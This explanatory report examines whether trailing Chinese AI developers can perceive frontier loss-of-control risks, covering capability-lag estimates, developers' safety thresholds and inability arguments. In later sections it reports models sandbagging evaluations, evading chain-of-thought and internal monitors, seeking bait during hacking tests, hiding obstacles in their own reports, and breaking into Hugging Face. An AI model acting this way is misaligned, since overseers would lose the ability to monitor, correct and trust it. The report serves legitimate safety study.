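# Does a lead in AI capability let a state see and manage frontier risks? How developers in different countries judge their own systems

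## What has been claimed, and how far do Chinese models trail American ones?

On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, told reporters in Shanghai that AI developers in China may not yet be able to see the risks that American developers report, and that they may need to speed up until they can. He had been asked about recent American calls to slow AI development so that safeguards could catch up. Companies and governments in both countries disagree on the broader question of whether a lead in AI capability lets a developer or a state notice dangerous behaviour in its systems earlier and deal with it better.

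Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The risk that most alarms American developers is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Newspapers often call this "rogue AI". Much of the worry concerns agents, AI systems that plan tasks, make decisions and use software tools with little human supervision.

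To escape human control in this way, a model needs both the capability, such as the skill to find a flaw in a computer system and break in through it, and some propensity to use that capability without permission. Propensity is how often a model tends to do something harmful or unauthorised. A very capable model may almost never act outside its instructions, while a mediocre one may try often and mostly fail. The indices that researchers use to compare American and Chinese models measure capability, so a model's place on them does not show its propensity.

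### Xu's answer, and three claims that became one

The two English records of what Xu told the reporters differ in important ways. Reuters reported the session the same day in *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026), and Huawei (2026) issued its own summary on 30 September. In both, Xu argues that American model providers have so much computing power that maybe only they know how advanced their models are. In Huawei's summary, he also contrasts this with China, where most models are open-source and outsiders can follow their progress fairly well.

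He then turned to risk. As Reuters quoted him, "maybe" the Americans can feel and perceive a kind of AI risk that developers in China cannot. The company's text is milder, and about something slightly different: the "market feeling about AI risks might be weaker in China" than in the United States. On speed it is the company's text that is blunter. Reuters quoted Xu as thinking that "maybe" Chinese providers "may need to" speed up. In Huawei's version they simply "need to speed up their pace" to a level where they could also feel the risks, and the "maybe" moves to the next sentence, on whether they would then feel as the Americans do. Both records have him asking for a balance between driving AI development and managing its risks. (Huawei sells the chips on which a faster Chinese effort would run, so he was not a disinterested witness.)

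Headlines condensed all this. In Taiwan, the headline of NOWnews' *放緩AI恐慌？* said that Chinese AI was not yet "qualified" to fear loss of control and should sprint ahead. The article attributed to Huawei's leadership the view that Chinese AI was nowhere near the stage at which safety risks deserve worry. On the mainland, the headline of IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) ended "Chinese models are weaker and so need to speed up". Reuters' headline referred only to what Chinese developers can see, but its first sentence said they were not yet advanced enough to "experience" the risks, which could mean either that they cannot see the risks or that their systems do not yet pose them.

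There are three separate claims here. The hazard claim is that weaker models cannot cause a loss of control. The perception claim is that the developers of weaker models cannot see the risk, because their own systems have not yet behaved in the ways that frighten the Americans. The policy claim is that these developers should therefore build faster. Xu made the perception and policy claims, and hedged both with "maybe" in the words Reuters quoted. He did not make the hazard claim in either record, and it is largely the headline writers' reading of him.

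What the perception claim implies depends on whether the hazard claim is true. If weaker models cannot cause a loss of control, their developers are right to see no danger yet. If weaker models can cause one, developers who fail to notice are part of the problem, and building faster adds to the danger until they notice. The policy claim also assumes that developers cannot learn enough about the risk from other people's models, and that they could handle it once they met it in their own. Xu argued for neither assumption, though it would be unfair to expect much more from a few sentences at a press session about computer architecture.

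The perception claim has at least some support from outside Huawei. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy, told the *Wall Street Journal* that progress is faster in the United States and that people in its labs "may see more dangerous things" than people in Chinese ones. Stan (2026) set this remark beside Xu's in *‘Speed up their pace’*. How much more people in American labs could be seeing depends partly on how far ahead those labs are.

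### How researchers measure the lag

A capability lag is the time by which one country's or developer's best models trail the best in the world on a stated measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it as D − T, where D is the trailing model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. For example, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a combination of hard benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag is 3.4 months. But by then the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag in months therefore measures how long ago the leading models reached a given score, and readers need to compare the scores themselves to see how much the leaders have improved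 since.

Most published estimates compare open models with closed ones, and only indirectly Chinese models with American ones. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it ("open-source", Xu's word, is the looser everyday term). People can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or a partner's. The comparison is a reasonable stand-in for the national one because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. The match is imperfect, since Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have both released open ones. These exceptions made little difference in the scores published in May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The open Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6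 Plus at 149.1, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b scored much lower, at 140.8.

Those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. By this measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months and around 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly.

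The scores are too uncertain to conclude much from a change in the lag from three months to four. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in a version dated 18 November 2025, which makes Kimi's lag at least five months, a month above the average. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi, 148.4 to 159.3, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5, 155.4 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi and scored 158.2.

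### Cyber capability

Tests of specific dangerous skills are more informative about loss of control than a general index, and testers have compared models most closely on computer hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its first analysis of the hacking gap between open and closed models in July 2026. It judged GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. On narrow tasks, which each test one skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long chain of steps, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The institute therefore estimated the gap at four months on the narrow tasks and seven on the cyber ranges. A second Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, also matched older closed systems, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight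 models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute's earlier internal evaluations had put the gap at 6 to 10 months, so the hacking gap had narrowed while Epoch's general gap was widening a little.

The figure applies only to hacking. In other areas, such as biology or deceiving overseers, the models could rank differently and the gaps between them could be larger or smaller.

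The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This finding is compatible with a lag of 4 to 7 months because closed models had improved unusually quickly during that period. In April 2026, according to AISI, two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. GLM-5.2 came out in June with roughly the abilities of a February model on the short tasks, so even a four-month lag included those jumps.

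By autumn Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI had a separate index for cyber tasks. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, placed the new model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in an entry dated 16 October.

| Estimate | Measure | Trailing model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability index | Best open-weight models, average | 3 months |
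| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models | about 7 months |
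| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because the lag itself varies by task and over time. GLM-5.2, for example, was further behind on long hacking operations than on short hacking exercises. The lag also shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and then grows until the next release, so an average over months will rarely match a measurement of one new model.

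The rest comes from the testers' choices. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, examined why the American centre's comparisons show a larger gap than Epoch's index, which has put the gap at roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. The centre includes a private benchmark, PortBench, and scores the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. Both choices strongly affect the overall rating. The newsletter also criticises both organisations for testing coding with a bare command line and a fixed budget of text, whereas developers train their models to work inside a fuller harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work. A simple set-up makes the comparison uniform but shows less of what each model can do in use.

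Private benchmarks matter because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or otherwise, and raise a model's score by more than its ability. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on public tests would then become nearly eight months. The post also cautions that private tests can overstate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is. The same trend appeared in both sets of data, which is some reassurance that it is real.

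So a range of about three to eight months covers the published numbers and the most obvious correction to them. It is harder to correct for models that outsiders cannot test, since all these figures come from models they could. Xu's remark that only the Americans know how advanced their models are fairly describes this limit. Developers use new models inside the company, sometimes long before release, a practice known as internal deployment. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, their staff see systems that are further ahead of Chinese ones than any public index shows. That would support the perception claim, which is about what developers see inside their own companies.

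### Computing power and the future of the lag

Xu traced the American lead to computing power, where the gap is much wider than a lag of a few months would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about eleven times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ used for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Moonshot released its model more than five months later, and a later developer can evidently reach a similar score with much less computation.

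Hardware is the obstacle to going faster. Stan's *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, described Huawei's accelerators as roughly two generations behind the leading international chips. They said frontier training in China still relies largely on international hardware accessed through offshore partners. Xu did not dispute the shortage. In the fuller transcript of his session, 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), he expected world supply and demand for AI chips to balance around 2029, and perhaps later in mainland China. Chinese developers would have trouble following his advice soon, although his colleague Liao Heng, chief scientist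 of Huawei's chip arm, expects six or seven Chinese labs to attempt much larger models within two years.

The lag could also grow if American developers achieve recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems in a loop that may speed itself up. If the loop works, developers with better models will have an advantage in building the next ones, and a gap of months could widen quickly. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian lists recursive self-improvement and export controls among the ways Americans hope to extend their advantage. She also observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and that talk of China "catching up" has continued anyway.

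To illustrate what a lag of some months means for capability, suppose that the length of the cyber tasks the best models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4.7 months. A model that trails by L months then completes tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4.7), which is about 1.8 for the British institute's lower figure of 4 months and about 2.8 for its upper figure of 7 months. If the leading model could manage a ten-hour task, the trailing one would manage a task of three and a half to five and a half hours. These numbers assume smooth growth, although the jump of April 2026 shows that progress is uneven. They also depend on the doubling time, and if it were seven months, the factors would be 1.5 and 2. Under any of these assumptions, if the lag holds steady, the trailing model reaches the leader's present level in 4 to 7 months. Chinese models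 would therefore pose, within a year, any hazard that they now lack only because they are behind.

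## When is a model too weak to escape human control?

The hazard claim, that weaker models cannot cause a loss of control, depends on how much ability a model would need to cause one. Developers try to settle this in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Below that level, the main protection is the model's weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, and that it did not expect this to last.

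### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one, even if it never plans to release the Critical model.

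| Ability | Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Stronger security, and safeguards against both misuse and misalignment |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
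| AI self-improvement | High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| AI self-improvement | Critical | Fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same halt |

A model that hacks well and works alone for long periods might break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which its developer runs it, or get around the monitoring. OpenAI would then have trouble tracking any other risk. So when a model reaches its High level of cyber capability, OpenAI wants safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as well as against criminals.

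OpenAI's framework sets no separate High or Critical levels for the abilities closest to escape. It puts them among its "research categories", which OpenAI studies because it cannot yet measure them well enough or because they matter mainly by weakening other safeguards. They include autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources) and long-range autonomy (its ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction). A model can therefore be below every threshold in the framework without having been judged against one for these abilities.

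This arrangement caused a dispute in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. Safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to implement the required misalignment safeguards. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated. The wording had puzzled outside readers before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, used the word "probably" when describing this requirement.

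OpenAI replied with an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm, whatever it might try to do. But saying that a model "had not demonstrated" an ability is a weaker claim than saying it lacks that ability. In July, OpenAI models reportedly worked independently for days during a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which would seem to meet the autonomy standard, as Fortune noted. The break-in does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it does suggest that OpenAI could rely on the inability argument for only about five months.

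OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, sets separate tiers for loss of control. A tier 1 model completes complex tasks but performs worse than human experts, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A tier 2 model performs long tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitors cannot rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. It matches safeguards to the model and how people will use it, and withholds the model if the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, though in August it promised to revise that too.

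### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Anthropic's thresholds depend on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic expects this risk mainly inside large AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Since the required ability is only moderate, a model behind the frontier might qualify if its developer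 gave it enough trust and access.

The threshold for automated research is much higher. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be about 81-fold (9 × 9).

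Anthropic thinks that once a system crosses the high-stakes threshold, its developer should make a strong argument that the system will not commit such sabotage. At first this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, access restrictions and evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive. It presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, and hopes to meet them but will not commit to doing so unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that in the first version of the policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not adequately protect a model before the next level.

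Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, and its main thresholds are called critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, a model reached one of these levels if it was so stealthy and aware of its situation that the company could not rule out its undermining human control. The current version, from April 2026, combines misalignment and AI research into one risk area and adds a set of "tracked" levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

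When a model reaches a relevant critical level, Google reviews a safety case before launching it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. For advanced AI research abilities, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the review to large internal deployments, since a model can do damage inside the company before customers use it.

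Chinese developers have a comparable domestic standard. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable risk. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line routinely while continuing to monitor it. Past the yellow line, they need stronger safeguards and a controlled deployment, and past the red line they should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory applies the lines to uncontrolled autonomous AI research, self-replication, strategic deception and collusion between models, among other risks. Anyone could use these lines to test the claim that Chinese models are not yet dangerous, without relying on an American definition.

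### A threshold based on computing power

The European Union uses a threshold based on training computation, which needs no test of behaviour. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may argue to the Commission that its model is an exception.

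A regulator can apply such a rule before a model's release, and a developer cannot avoid it by testing badly. However, computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took more than six times the threshold, while training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half of it. The presumption would therefore cover the American model but not the Chinese one, which scored almost as well, although the Commission can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds.

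### What an inability argument has to show

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has written a template for developers in roughly the position Xu described. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* lets a company whose models are well behind the frontier begin with cheap benchmarks. The company needs no fuller evaluation as long as its models score below set levels on tests of general ability and hazard-related tests, and have not been specially trained on chemical or biological data. METR's example conservatively sets these levels below the best models of early 2024. The leading Chinese models of 2026 are far above those levels, so their developers would need the full evaluation.

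Judging whether a model is too weak to escape human control starts with a specific harm, such as sabotaging safety research or launching an unauthorised copy of a model, because "loss of control" is too vague to test. A developer who says "our models are not there yet" would have to specify what the models cannot yet do.

The developer then lists the abilities that the harm requires and looks for one the model lacks. If a model must find a flaw, exploit it and stay hidden afterwards, failing at any one of these prevents the harm. METR looks for prerequisite tasks, which are so basic to the dangerous ability that a model that cannot do them very likely lacks it. This inference depends on the task really being a prerequisite. For example, a model that cannot discover unknown flaws can still get into a system if someone has left the password in a readable file.

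Showing that the model cannot do the task requires serious elicitation, which means trying hard to draw out the most the model can do. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect weak testing. METR wants testers to try what a malicious person with the full model might try, including fine-tuning it (training it further) to attempt harmful tasks, connecting it to the most useful tools, and having several copies work together. This matters especially for Chinese developers that publish their weights, because strangers can do all of these things after release. OpenAI likewise says that testers should consider fine-tuning when a developer will release the weights, and it treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

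Even experienced developers get elicitation wrong. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). If that is still true, a reassuring result from a Chinese developer may partly reflect weaker testing.

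Because tests miss things, the developer also needs a margin between the model's measured ability and the dangerous level. Nobody has a reliable way to set the size of that margin. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in scale, but the company conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and its assessments were more subjective than it liked. It began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

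OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that a model has reached it, so seeing no sign of the ability is not enough to avoid the safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it reached a firm finding.

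A finding that a model is too weak to escape human control is also valid only for a limited time. METR recommends repeating the evaluation when a new model uses four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months, since better tools and prompting can add abilities to a model without further training. But six months is about as long as the lag behind the leading developer. Suppose a developer four months behind the leader tests its models in September and again in March. It could reach the leader's September level in January and not test for it until March, unless the growth in compute prompted an earlier test.

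METR accepts that a developer can sometimes show that its model lacks an ability by comparing it with another model that testers have already evaluated. A trailing developer can therefore argue "we are behind, so we are safe", but only if the stronger model also lacked the dangerous ability. Being weaker than Astra, which has the ability, is little evidence that a model lacks it. Being weaker than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence, since OpenAI placed Sol at High, but it can only help to rule out Critical.

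### How a weaker model can still cause trouble

A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which developers call sandbagging. Even for tier 1, its lowest tier for loss of control, OpenAI's examples include a model that can tell when it is under evaluation if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed. Whether a model would do this without instruction depends on its propensities. OpenAI advises testers either to find a method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Arguments that a model is too weak to escape control are therefore most reliable for models too weak to notice the test, and become less reliable as models improve.

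Running many copies of a model creates a different problem, because testers usually run a task a limited number of times and can miss rare successes. Suppose that a model succeeds at some break-in once in every 1,000 attempts. In 100 tests there is a 90% chance that it never succeeds (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and the testers may well conclude that it cannot. If a developer then runs 1,000 copies once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The chance could be higher if the copies share what they learn, and would be lower if they all repeat the same mistake. Developers already sell products that work this way, such as GPT-5.6, which has a mode that divides complex tasks among subagents.

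A model can also pose a serious hazard even when its developer is right about what it cannot do. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws and parts of an exploit but could not carry out a complete cyberattack on its own in tests (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity*, 2026). OpenAI added that no evaluation can cover every real-world scenario. Irregular, an outside security lab, also found that Sol struggled with well-defended targets.

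OpenAI later gave Sol extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and placed bait in the surrounding infrastructure. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These tests measured what Sol attempted, and a model that makes such attempts does not need to defeat a hardened target if its developer leaves a weak one within reach. A model could therefore pose this danger without reaching the Critical cyber level, which concerns hardened systems. Astra, the more capable model, made no attempts in the same tests, so it was less inclined than Sol to make them, unless it recognised the bait.

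OpenAI now relies less on any single line. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external release. At each stage, staff consider whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and the access it will have. The company also concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models, and that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

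### When trailing models might reach the Critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. If that lag stays constant, trailing developers will reach Astra's level between early January and early April 2027.

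The later part of this range is more likely. AISI's upper figure came from long operations, which resemble the unassisted attacks in OpenAI's definition more than narrow tasks do. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 also points to March or April. But this range is counted from 1 September, when OpenAI reached its conclusion, and Astra had the ability before then. Counting from 7 August, when OpenAI first said it could not rule the level out, gives an earlier range of early December to early March.

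OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so by the same calculation, developers 4 to 7 months behind would have reached that level between June and September. If the estimate is even roughly right, the claim that trailing models are too weak to be dangerous is already out of date for High and will be out of date for Critical within months.

The lag stays constant only if trailing developers take as long to make the leader's recent progress as the leader did. If they moved 25% faster, they would need 3.2 to 5.6 months instead of 4 to 7, and would reach Astra's level between early December and mid-February. If they moved 25% slower, they would need 5.3 to 9.3 months and would reach it between February and June.

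The lag behind the leading developers could shrink or grow. Trailing developers can reach a given score with less computing power than the leader needed, and better tools can improve models they have already released. The leaders may also slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Such pauses reduce the lag if others keep going. But the lag could grow because Chinese developers are short of chips, and American ones may use their stronger models to speed up their own research. OpenAI has also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, which leaves competitors less to study and copy. A sudden jump like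 that of April 2026 could also take the leaders further ahead, though it would not change when others reach the level Astra had in September.

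## How do developers in different countries describe their own models?

The largest American developers release each major model with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Chinese developers have made their best-known statements about risk elsewhere, including in a research paper, a plan announced to staff and comments to reporters.

These kinds of statement deserve different weight. A developer that reports that its model tested below a fixed threshold has offered evidence, and outsiders can question the test. If a developer has published no result, its model may be harmless or dangerous, and it may have unpublished test results. An engineer who tells a reporter that the danger seems distant is giving an opinion, perhaps a well-informed one.

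Developers condense even their test results before publishing them. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how they reduce internal evidence to scorecards, threshold statements and capability labels, and tie the labels to policies they wrote themselves. A label such as "High" or "low" has a definite meaning only within one company's policy, so it is difficult to compare even two American developers.

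### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, lists the precautions the company now takes internally. It isolates Astra and similar models more strictly, encrypts checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and monitors everything the models do, including their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

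OpenAI's findings on propensity are mixed. It judges Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

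The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because a model that reveals less may be flagged less often even if it behaves no better. OpenAI points out that Astra evaded monitoring mainly when testers told it to, and that its alignment tests as a whole show fewer violations. It has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the model may be able to evade monitoring only on tasks that need little reasoning. Still, the company concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment that do not depend on reading the chain of thought. On 22 September, after the release, OpenAI (2026) updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations and added the new results to the system card's appendix.

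OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi quotes its system card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI again reports Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and for the first time reports High for AI self-improvement in a model it has released. The self-improvement tests include finding out why real OpenAI experiments failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI found that the new Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, evades monitoring of its chain of thought better in some tests, and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work.

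The outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra reached different conclusions. AISI placed it at the frontier for hacking, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. thezvi thinks the model probably detected that it was being tested and held back. That is possible, but testers can also disagree simply because they set different tasks.

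### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern making new ones. Anthropic bases its CB-2 judgment partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. The company believes these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

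Anthropic finds that Opus 5.5 is far from able to substitute for its scientists and engineers in AI research. Its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic reports hacking separately from the evaluations its scaling policy requires. It doesn't assign a level for hacking, but says it sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities.

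Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records the change, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks later in August, supports the rating with a series of numbered claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an argument from inability. Others concern propensity, such as the claim that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others hold that safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic is therefore not claiming that its models are too weak to do catastrophic harm.

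Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. The company has also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report, so readers comparing "not reached" findings across reports need to check whether the threshold has changed.

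Two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

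Anthropic says the findings of external testing are consistent with its own conclusion on AI research. METR claims less for its work, which did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold and did not assess the model's alignment. Its evaluation therefore gives some outside support to Anthropic's view on research speed, but none to the "low" rating.

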